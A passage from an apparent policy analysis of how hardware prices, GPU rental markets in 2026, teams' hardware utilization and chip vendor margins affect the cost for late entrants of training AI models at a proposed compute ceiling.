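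The trend looks much less favourable when measured by the price of the whole rack. A developer can't train without the memory, the links between chips and the cooling. The same Morgan Stanley estimate, reported in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, lists memory separately at over $2 million per rack, up from about $374,000 for Blackwell. The table divides each system's total price by its number of GPUs. The H100 and GB200 prices are SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI collected, and the speeds are peak figures.

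| System | Price per GPU, whole system included | 16-bit speed per $1,000 (10^12 FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed per $1,000 (10^12 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 2023 | $34,000 | 29 | 58 |
| GB200 rack | $44,000–$49,000 | 51–57 | 102–114 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 2026 | $108,000 | 37 | 162 |

Speed per dollar in 8-bit arithmetic rises by about half from the GB200 to Rubin. Nvidia began shipping the GB200 in volume around the end of 2024 and planned to do the same with Rubin at the end of 2026, so the gain is roughly 22% a year. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin rack delivers less speed per dollar than a GB200 rack. Rubin's price could also be higher than these estimates assume. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports a higher forecast from another bank, which expects memory prices to keep rising. At $9.1 million a rack, the gain in 8-bit speed per dollar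 would be about 13% a year.

Peak speeds may understate Rubin's performance in practice, since its memory is also 2.8 times as fast as the GB200's. Nvidia projects that Rubin could train a very large model in a month with a quarter of the GPUs that the GB200 would need. At the rack prices above, that would cut hardware costs by about 40%, but this is the vendor's own projection for one kind of model, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, measured five times the performance per dollar on early samples, but for running a finished model, where memory speed usually matters more than in training.

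Rubin's cost per operation therefore depends on how much of the work a developer can do in 8 bits and on the price of memory. The whole-rack figures are closer than the bare-chip score to what a late entrant would pay. One generation isn't enough to show that the trend has slowed, particularly when a memory shortage has raised the price.

### What would end the gains

Some sources of progress are running out. Epoch AI expects little more from lower precision, because the 8-bit and 4-bit formats now in use can't shrink much further. Individual pieces of silicon have also stopped growing, because the machines that print circuits can't expose more than 858 square millimetres at once, and Nvidia's largest chips reached that limit years ago. Blackwell and Rubin join two such pieces in one package. This makes the chip faster but uses twice the silicon, so the cost per operation falls much less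 than the speed rises.

If chips' speed grew only as fast as their number of transistors, and their price stayed the same, performance per dollar would rise by about 27% a year. Even that requires new manufacturing processes, which depend on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features.

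From early 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were still on the H100, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year, mainly through small price cuts, general inflation and a changing mix of purchases. This suggests how fast it would improve if no better chips came out, though progress could be slower if a shortage pushed prices up, or faster if Nvidia had to cut its margins.

### How long a fixed run takes to get cheaper

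The waiting time worked out earlier depends on the doubling time T. If performance per dollar grows by a share g each year, T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), and the time until a fixed run is k times cheaper is

t = ln k / ln(1 + g)

If operations per dollar grow 49% a year, the formula gives 2.303 / 0.399 = 5.8 years for a tenfold fall in cost per operation. The table applies it to the main estimates.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Years to a tenfold fall | Years to a hundredfold fall |
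|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | top of Epoch AI's interval | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 49% | Epoch AI's central estimate | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| 36% | bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 7.5 | 15 |
| 32% | doubling every 2.5 years | 8.3 | 17 |
| 22% | GB200 to Rubin racks, 8-bit | 12 | 23 |
| 6% | early 2023 to mid-2024 | 40 | 79 |

The formula assumes steady progress, but buyers see little change for a year or two and then a large improvement. It also applies to purchase prices, and rents can move differently for years at a time. For example, the rent for an H100 rose in 2026 even as better chips came out. In the reference case, buying the chips for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP cost $13 million. If operations per dollar grow 49% a year, the same capacity would cost $1.3 million after 5.8 years, but at 22% a year that would take almost twelve years.

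The gap between the resulting prices grows much wider over decades. The chips for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP cost about $13 billion in the reference case. After twenty years of 49% annual gains, they would cost about $4.5 million, which thousands of companies could afford. They would cost around $240 million with 22% gains and still $4 billion with 6% gains.

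## Rental prices for AI chips, and their rise in 2026

Better chips make a training run at the compute ceiling cheaper for a renter only if rents fall too, and in 2026 rents rose. An hour on an H100 cost about $1.70 on a one-year contract in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, and short-term rents were higher still in September and October. By then, a computing operation on a rented chip cost not much less than in early 2023. Buyers did better. According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing speed at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023.

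### How cloud companies price a GPU-hour

Cloud companies sell GPU-hours in three ways. An on-demand customer pays a posted price and can stop at any time. A customer who reserves chips commits to a period of months or years and typically pays a quarter of the bill in advance. A spot customer gets idle chips, often at a discount, but the cloud company can take them back at short notice. (Index makers also use "spot price" for any short-term rent.)

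Most of the GPU rental market is in reserved contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). AI labs often sign for four or five years and rent tens of thousands of GPUs at once. On-demand sellers change their posted prices only occasionally, when too many chips sit idle or none are left, so posted prices tend to lag behind contract prices.

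A 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,200 H100s, which in practice means renting them on a contract of about three months. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory) in early 2026, half the providers it asked were completely sold out. A newcomer may therefore be unable to rent 3,200 at any quoted price.

### What the price indices measure

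Several companies publish rental indices, and each uses different price data. Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, uses only completed rentals (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index that draws on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusts them for differences in configuration. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about one-year H100 contracts and publishes the range of the middle half of their answers.

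SemiAnalysis also has an hourly index, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines the survey with prices from many clouds and gives the most weight to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google. Hyperscalers' list prices are far higher than those of neoclouds. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found on-demand H100s for $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces and $12.29 at a hyperscaler. In the second half of 2023 the composite index stood at $6.62, while one-year contracts cost $2.65 to $3.30.

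Other indices leave the hyperscalers out. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method, averages advertised on-demand prices from 15 smaller clouds ("neoclouds") and marketplaces, and no seller can count for more than a quarter of the result. If a seller's average price changes by more than a third between two hourly readings, the index drops that seller until its price is within 30% of the median. This filters out errors, but it would also make the index slower to reflect a genuine jump. S&P Global Energy announced daily GPU prices, starting on 4 December 2026, under its Platts brand, which commodity traders use widely. According to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, they cover only short-term rentals from neoclouds so far.

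The gap in mid-October between completed rentals at $2.74 and advertised prices at $3.53 comes from these differences. The index of completed rentals also gives more weight to larger deals, where customers negotiate discounts. Both figures are for short-term access to single GPUs. No freely published index tracks the price of renting several thousand linked H100s for three months, which a run near the ceiling needs.

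Even indices of completed rentals can disagree. Ornn's H100 price was $3.28 on 7 September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The index that was at $2.74 in October had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it was at about $2.62 in mid-September, a fifth below Ornn's figure from nine days earlier. Ornn's price had also moved between the mid-$2 range and over $3 within a month, so a single day's price is a poor basis for a budget.

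### The price of an H100 since 2023

The table applies the reference case to several of these prices. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.94 million GPU-hours. The price for the SemiAnalysis survey is the midpoint of the published range.

| Date | H100 price per hour | What the price measures | Cost of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $21.2 million |
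| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 | one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $16.3 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $13.9 million |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $11.8 million |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $16.3 million |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | completed short-term rentals (Ornn) | $22.8 million |
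| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | $19.0 million |
| 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | advertised on-demand prices (EconoTimes) | $24.5 million |

Only the first five rows form a single series. In it, the rent fell by about a fifth each year until October 2025 and then rose 38% in five months. The later rows are for shorter rentals, which usually cost more per hour. Ornn's estimates for August put the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract at 86% of the one-month price. Applying that ratio to September's $3.28 gives about $2.83 for a one-year contract and $19.6 million for the run. By this rough conversion, rents had risen about two thirds since October 2025, rather than the 93% found by comparing the two rows directly.

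SemiAnalysis' composite index barely moved while one-year contract prices were rising, probably because so many of its inputs are posted prices. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. The rise was also slow to reach customers with old contracts, some of whom renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. By November, Nvidia was telling investors that customers renewing multiyear contracts for H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The neocloud IREN also reported new H100 contracts at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*.

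News reports disagree about how much rents rose in 2026, even when they use the same chart, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz drew from Ornn's data. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports rises since January of 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the older A100. Asianet Newsable reports 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. It explains that the 9% to 143% figures measure how far rents were above a straight-line path on which a GPU loses its value over six years. The Russian article therefore seems to have mistaken that gap for the rise since January.

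In Ornn's own prices, the size of the rise depends more on the starting date than on this mix-up. The venture investor Tunguz reported Ornn's B200 price at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April. By 7 September it was $6.75, almost triple the early March price. The rise since January is smaller, because B200 rents fell by up to 23% in the first quarter.

### Whether newer chips are cheaper to rent

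The costs below are for three chips at Ornn's index prices for 7 September, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization for each. All three are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so their ranking would be the same.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Peak 16-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Cost of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 1.0 | $2.3 million |
| H200 | $4.56 | 1.0 | $3.2 million |
| B200 | $6.75 | 2.25 | $2.1 million |

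The B200 is a generation newer than the H100 but only 9% cheaper per operation. The gap is 18% in posted prices on Akash Network (2026), a cloud marketplace, where the August medians from 69 providers are $3.38 for the H100 and $6.22 for the B200. Both gaps are small compared with the near doubling of performance per dollar that Epoch AI found when buyers moved from the H100 to the GB200.

The H200 is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic but rents for 39% more. Customers pay for its memory, which helps most in running trained models. A training run on H200s would need 56% utilization to match the cost per operation of one on H100s at 40%.

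The A100 has about a third of the H100's 16-bit speed, so its rent would have to be about $1.02 an hour to match the H100's cost per operation. It also lacks the H100's circuits for 8-bit training. The A100 compares better at running models. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by Ornn in September 2026, calculates the rent needed to produce a million tokens (pieces of text) on fully used chips. That rent was $0.12 on the A100, $0.15 on the B200 and $0.27 on the H100 for a model that uses only part of its network for each token. For an older model that uses its whole network each time, it was $0.16 on the B200, $0.26 on the H100 and about $0.28 on the A100. The A100 figures are rough because they combine measurements from different setups with one estimate.

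In this market, rents follow what a chip can earn by running models, even for developers who only want to train them. The cheapest chip per operation can also become expensive quickly. At Ornn's early March price, a 10^24 FLOP run on B200s would have cost $0.7 million, a third of the September cost. Few newcomers could have rented at that price, though, because SemiAnalysis found B200s almost impossible to get that month.

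### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to growing demand for running models. Early in 2026, many more people began using image and video generators and coding agents, which call a model many times for a single task. AI companies had also raised a lot of money and were using it to rent chips.

Ornn's figures for the A100 fit this account. Between March and September, the share of listed A100s in use rose from 74% to 90%, while the number listed grew 13% and the price rose 20%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100s at a higher price, which a drop in A100 supply alone can't explain. But demand for A100s would also rise if customers couldn't get newer chips, and Ornn doesn't claim to know the cause.

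Newer chips were scarce. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. 정 reports that companies short of the newest Nvidia chips turned to the H100 instead. Memory prices rose sharply, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Financing also limited new clusters. In a separate analysis of GPU loans, SemiAnalysis reports that lenders mostly want a hyperscaler or another customer with top credit to guarantee the rent.

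The demand explanation fits poorly with the change in spending later in the year. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that business spending on AI slowed sharply even though usage surged, because token prices had plunged. Nvidia put the drop at nearly 60% since May. If customers' spending on AI had set rents directly, the slowdown should have lowered them, though long contracts and investors' money may have delayed the effect. The evidence suggests that demand started the rise and that late deliveries and expensive servers prolonged it, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

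### What would bring rents down

In spring, SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising and named three things to watch: how many new chips come online, whether shortages of chips and memory get worse, and whether AI companies' revenue keeps growing. By late November there were signs that rents had begun to fall. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, relaying a report by The Information, cites a manager at a company that runs AI models as saying that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out its spare chips, cut its price for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11 an hour.

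Some of this supply came from AI companies that had rented too much. Brokers told The Information that startups were quietly trying to pass on the extra servers. More came from Asian data centers that had planned to serve Chinese customers but began offering their capacity to American buyers after new US export rules. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rent of the B300, a later Blackwell chip, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. A year earlier it had been $4.55.

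Rents fell unevenly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose in the week to 28 November. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports that Ornn, Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis still described rents as fairly stable in early December, though their data come mostly from neoclouds and may miss what hyperscalers charge.

A compute cap could also lower chip rental prices. Labs that could no longer train above the ceiling would have spare chips, and late entrants could rent them for runs at the ceiling. If the labs used those chips to run models for customers instead, any drop in prices would be smaller.

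Ornn's August estimates of long-term contract prices give a rough idea of how fast traders expect rents to fall. The price of a five-year H100 contract implies that the fourth and fifth years cost 47% of the one-month price, a fall of about 17% a year. For the B200 the figure is 31%, a fall of about 25% a year. These are analysts' estimates, not binding offers. If the reference price of $2.74 fell to 47% of that, a run of 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s would cost about $8.9 million around 2030, and less if newer chips were by then cheaper to rent per operation.

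## How much of the hardware's capacity new teams manage to use

A developer who rents chips pays for every hour, however little of their speed the training run uses. The reference case assumes a run that averages 40% of peak speed, which Meta came close to with Llama 3 in 2024. Among public and first-time teams whose reports allow a calculation, most averaged between 15% and 30%. At those levels, the same number of operations costs 1.3 to 2.7 times as much as in the reference case.

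### Where the speed goes

The losses multiply together:

utilization = s × t × k

Here s is the speed within a training step as a share of the chips' peak, t is the share of elapsed time the chips spend training, and k is the share of training steps that end up in the finished model. A team with s = 45%, t = 90% and k = 98% averages about 40% of peak, the product of the three. If the team also counts abandoned runs, k is lower and the result describes the cost of the whole programme rather than the final run.

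Engineers call s "model FLOPs utilization". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

s = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak speed

Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, plus a smaller term that grows with the length of the text. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, are for making the prediction, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameter. The guide advises teams to aim for more than 40% of the hardware's capacity and to look for a fault if they get less than 30%.

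Waiting lowers s. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so developers divide the model and its data among many GPUs, which exchange results during every step. The guide estimates the overhead of this exchange at 10% to 15% for one common method on 64 GPUs. If a scheduler scatters a job across a 512-GPU cluster instead of using neighbouring servers, congestion can make the job two to three times slower. GPUs also wait for data from their own memory. Some developers use a pipeline, in which each group of GPUs holds a few of the model's layers. The calculation runs from the first layers to the last and then back, so the groups with the last layers are idle at the start of a batch and again at its end, while the groups with the first layers finish. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, advises teams to consider doing without a pipeline if their GPUs have enough memory and the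 batches are small.

Failures lower t because the GPUs work in lockstep, so one broken chip usually stops them all. The team then replaces the server, loads the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the half-trained model) and repeats the training steps done since it was saved. Saving checkpoints and starting up also take time.

The factor k falls when training itself goes wrong. While Meta was training OPT-175B, the model's error sometimes shot up, and the team had to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with smaller adjustments to its weights, according to *OPT* (2022). Few teams report how many training steps they discard this way.

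### What experienced teams achieve

Nvidia's engineers reached 163 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 52% of peak, on 3,072 A100s, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Google reached 46% of peak on 6,144 of its TPU chips when it trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with the system described in *MegaScale* (2024).

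Published figures for Llama 3 cover both s and t. Meta trained the largest version on up to 16,384 H100s, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes 38% to 43% of peak for the Llama 3.1 runs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, including at least one a day for planned maintenance. It still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled all but three interruptions without significant help from people. Multiplying the two factors gives 34% to 39%, or a little more, since the time share was above 90%. The reference case's 40% is therefore typical of a very good team rather than an average one.

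Since then the best teams have cut the time they lose. ByteDance kept a job on 9,600 GPUs training for up to 97% of a three-month period (*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025). Meta reached 95% to 97% on about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026).

### What public and first-time teams achieve

Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, is the best-documented case of a public newcomer. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it in 2025 on Alps, a supercomputer they share with climate researchers and other scientists. According to *Apertus* (2025), the training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, and at full scale each of the 4,096 GPUs processed 723 tokens per second. That works out to 33% of the GPU's 16-bit peak.

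The team estimates that repeating the run with the early problems solved would realistically take about 90 days on those GPUs. The GPUs would then average only 21% of peak, so t would be about 65%. At the reference rent, the 90 days would cost $24 million, compared with $13 million for a team that averaged 40% of peak.

Little of the trouble came from the model. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe a string of faults in the layers beneath it:

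- Mismatched versions of two networking programs made communication between GPUs unstable.
- A bug in the Linux kernel crashed servers during long jobs. Developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel that the centre had validated still lacked it.
- The operating system left cached files in the GPUs' memory, and jobs then ran out of space.
- A faulty compiler library made large jobs almost certain to crash at startup.
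- Other users' traffic on the shared storage system slowed training unpredictably.

*Democratizing AI* (2025), which tested different training software on Alps, also found large swings in speed between runs, even with the whole machine reserved.

The Swiss team's next training run wasn't much faster. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that further training of the 70-billion-parameter model ran at 20% to 33% of peak on 2,048 GPUs. Startup, checkpoints and stalls cut this by roughly another 30%, to between 14% and 23% of peak. The main stages ran as 101 separate jobs over 734 hours, so a failure or the end of a time slot interrupted training about every seven hours. The speed was low partly because the team had chosen to double the length of the texts it trained on, which takes more computation and memory.

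The table puts these runs beside others. The overall figures for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Swiss models are calculations from published numbers.

| Run | Year of report | Chips | Speed within steps (share of peak) | Time spent training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 2022 | 992 A100s | up to 47% | not reported | unknown |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | not reported | unknown |
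| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | over 90% | 34–39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | not reported | not reported | 30% |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 4,096 GH200s | 33% | about 65% | 21% |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | up to 512 A100s | up to 31% | not reported | 21% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 2026 | 2,048 GH200s | 20–33% | about 70% | 14–23% |

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training EngGPT2, a smaller "sovereign" model, took 250,000 GPU-hours, which its developers value at €500,000, and 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would cost almost €9 million. About half of the extra cost over the reference case comes from the low utilization, and most of the rest comes from using A100s, which are much slower than H100s.

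A rough calculation for Korea's Solar Open gives a similar result. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage, 2026) describes a plan to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months using 480 B200s. The model uses 12 billion parameters per token, so the formula gives at least 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 17% of what the chips could have performed in that time.

Experience alone doesn't seem to determine how much of the hardware's capacity a team uses. Within training steps, the Swiss newcomers used about the same share as the 30% that DeepSeek's skilled team achieved overall. The newcomers' larger disadvantage was the time they lost between steps.

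### Failures and the size of the cluster

Failure rates are easier to compare per server. OPT-175B trained on 124 servers, assuming eight GPUs each. In two months, its team counted at least 35 manual restarts and estimated more than 70 automatic ones, or about 14 restarts a day per 1,000 servers. Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly 4 a day per 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers for Meta's more recent run. Meta's hardware and its handling of faults have both improved since OPT, and these numbers don't show how much each contributed.

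A newcomer in 2025 did worse than Meta's latest figure, but by less than a factor of ten. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses the 63-server cluster on which Upstage trained Solar Open. Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for running such clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 a day per 1,000 servers. A few of these were servers that had only slowed down. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it.

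These figures give a rough idea of t for a newcomer at each ceiling. A run of 10^24 FLOP over 90 days needs 320 H100s, or 40 servers. At Lablup's failure rate, a server would fail about every five days, and the downtime would take up 2% to 3% of the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 400 servers, with about two failures a day. The team loses 16% of its time if each failure stops the job for 1.9 hours, and 27% if each stops it for 3.3 hours. A newcomer therefore needs good automation for handling failures at the higher ceiling but not at the lower one.

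Even expert teams struggle to use their hardware's full capacity at the highest proposed ceilings. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that each train on different data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would need 320,000 H100s. If failures rose in proportion, one would occur about every six minutes, and a team that restarts all its GPUs each time would make almost no progress. Such a team would have to use fewer chips for longer, or newer chips that each do more work.

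Restarting the training program fixes some failures without a repair. *Leto* (2026), a proposal for faster recovery, cites a 256-GPU study in which restarting fixed 73% of failures, but also 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed only 23%. This may be another advantage of small clusters, although two studies are limited evidence.

Renting can make faulty hardware harder to avoid. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. An owner learns which servers are unreliable. The Abu Dhabi team behind the Falcon models rented 4,096 A100s for its largest model and received a new, anonymous selection of servers at every restart, so it couldn't keep a list of those likely to be faulty. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes the team's workaround, which was to run large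 test calculations at each startup to detect bad chips.

### The price of inexperience

Halving utilization doubles the GPU-hours a run needs, and therefore its cost. In the reference case, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million at 40% utilization and $38 million at 20%. The table also shows how long a newcomer would have to wait for better chips to make up the difference, if performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year.

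| Utilization | Rent for 10^25 FLOP | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Delay compared with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15 million | 2,600 | 0.6 years earlier |
| 40% | $19 million | 3,200 | none |
| 30% | $25 million | 4,300 | 0.7 years |
| 20% | $38 million | 6,400 | 1.7 years |
| 15% | $51 million | 8,600 | 2.5 years |

Low utilization sets a team back for longer when hardware improves more slowly. At the 22% a year estimated for Nvidia's newest racks, a team using 20% of its hardware's capacity would be 3.5 years behind one using 40%. If it buys its hardware, it also needs twice as many GPUs up front. At $40,000 each, 6,400 GPUs cost about $260 million, compared with $130 million for 3,200.

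The delay doesn't grow as chips improve, so an inexperienced late entrant can still eventually afford to train at the ceiling. The effect of inexperience may, however, be worst on the newest chips, which are the ones that make training cheaper. Lablup recounts that Upstage's team ran into compiler failures on B200s soon after their release because the supporting software hadn't caught up. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes similar trouble in Spain, where the team trained on a public cluster before it entered regular service, had to queue for servers once it opened to other users, and had to resubmit the job by hand after each error.

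New teams also use compute on abandoned runs and experiments. The Swiss team received 9 million GPU-hours for Apertus 1.5 and logged about 2 million in the production runs. The other 7 million aren't all waste, since they include later training stages and tests that any team would need, but only a small share of a newcomer's budget may go to the run that a cap would count.

### Why the reports are hard to compare

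Teams use different peak speeds to calculate utilization. A GPU's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so the same run can have a utilization of 30% measured against the 16-bit peak or 15% against the 8-bit peak. Xu and colleagues point out that a power limit keeps the chips in Alps from reaching their advertised speed. The Swiss team's utilization figures therefore make it look less efficient than it was.

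Applying a utilization rate to the wrong peak can lead a government to badly underestimate how many GPUs it needs. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a model in 150 days with about 350 H100s. It assumes 55.2% utilization, the same as ByteDance's record, but applies it to the 8-bit peak, which implies 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, nearly four times what DeepSeek sustained. Under the reference case's assumptions, the same model would need about 970 GPUs, and at 20% utilization it would need more than 1,900.

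The choice of which hours to count matters as much. The Swiss report gives about 6 million GPU-hours for the main Apertus run, excluding failures, downtime and early problems. Dividing by those hours gives a utilization of 32%, compared with 21% on the realistic 90-day schedule. Other teams publish their best stretch rather than their average. OPT's 47% and ByteDance's 97% are both "up to" figures. By contrast, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives 30% as a reasonable baseline for estimating a training run's compute.

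Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would face the same problem. The EU's hardware-based method estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. *Thomson* (2026), a report on another sovereign model, applies this method to a large model using the utilization its developers measured on a small one. If the true figure were 30% instead of 20%, the run would have used 50% more compute than declared. A developer that wanted to hide compute could understate its utilization.

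Failures are also under-reported. Lablup's count relies largely on GPU error codes, which miss faults in network cards and cables. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures, but cautions that this measures neither how often failures happened nor how long the system was down. Teams that gave up on a model rarely publish, so the published reports probably overstate how well new teams do.

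### What software, recipes and engineers can change

Free software now provides much of the speed within training steps. Nvidia publishes Megatron-LM, which it used for its 2021 result, and both Apertus and K2-V2 build on it. ByteDance reports that MegaScale is 1.34 times as efficient as Megatron-LM, which implies that Megatron-LM uses about 41% of the hardware's capacity on more than 12,000 GPUs. ByteDance's engineers ran that test, and newcomers with the same software have reached 20% to 33%, so the difference lies largely in how well a team fits the software to its machine.

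A poor choice of open program can waste as much of the hardware's capacity as inexperience. *MiCS* (2022) compares two ways of dividing a model with 100 billion parameters among 512 A100s. One reached 54% of the chips' peak performance, and the other, Microsoft's open DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, reached 20%. The faster system's developers ran the comparison and had a reason to tune their own system more carefully.

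Published recipes help most with known faults. When the Swiss team's speed fell tenfold during the Apertus 1.5 campaign, engineers found the cause sooner because they had diagnosed a similar problem before. They have since published the remedy. A fix for another network fault is now part of libfabric, the open networking library, so anyone who installs a recent version gets it. But recipes can't cover problems specific to a new machine. A storage bottleneck in the Korean cluster appeared only when about 60 servers were running, and earlier tests on two to four servers had not revealed it.

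Fixing faults like that one takes specialists, often from several companies. Upstage, the telecoms company SKT, Lablup, Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier VAST Data traced the bottleneck together from shared monitoring data. Engineers from Nvidia and HPE worked on the Swiss machine, Alps, which HPE built. The Swiss centre's own engineers rewrote one custom part of Apertus to run about 20% faster. Nobody has measured how much such help raises utilization over a whole run. A state that the suppliers may not sell to would have to do without most of this help.

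The ceiling also affects how much a team should spend on expertise. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% saves $19 million on a run of 10^25 FLOP, enough to pay a sizeable group of engineers. At 10^24 FLOP it saves $1.9 million, so a newcomer planning only one run might do better to accept the lower utilization.

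## Vendor margins and competition among chip suppliers

Chip companies' profits also raise the price of a training run at the ceiling. Nvidia sells its B200 GPU for roughly five times what it costs to make. If competition or weaker demand cut that profit, late entrants could afford a run at the ceiling sooner, even if chips stopped improving. At a 50% gross margin (the share of a product's price left after its production cost), the B200's price would fall by a factor of about 2.7, equal to 2.5 years of hardware progress at 49% a year. But margins could fall this way only once, and in late 2026 Nvidia was planning new prices to recover its rising costs.

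### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the chip's production cost as follows. The last row is the remainder of the total.

| Part | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
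| Logic die | $900 | 14% |
| Power supply, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The logic die, which does the computing, is one of the cheaper parts of an AI chip. A B200 contains two, each about 800 square millimetres. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer, the silicon disc from which it cuts the dies, and that about 60% of the dies work. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of this size, so a working pair costs about $900. The B200's 192 gigabytes of memory cost about $15 per gigabyte, or about $2,900 in total.

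Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory in one unit. If a finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost too. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages pass, and estimates the loss at $420 to $1,700 per good chip. The cost of packaging itself is also uncertain, because TSMC doesn't publish what it charges Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated the cost per chip by dividing Nvidia's estimated share of TSMC's packaging revenue by the number of chips.

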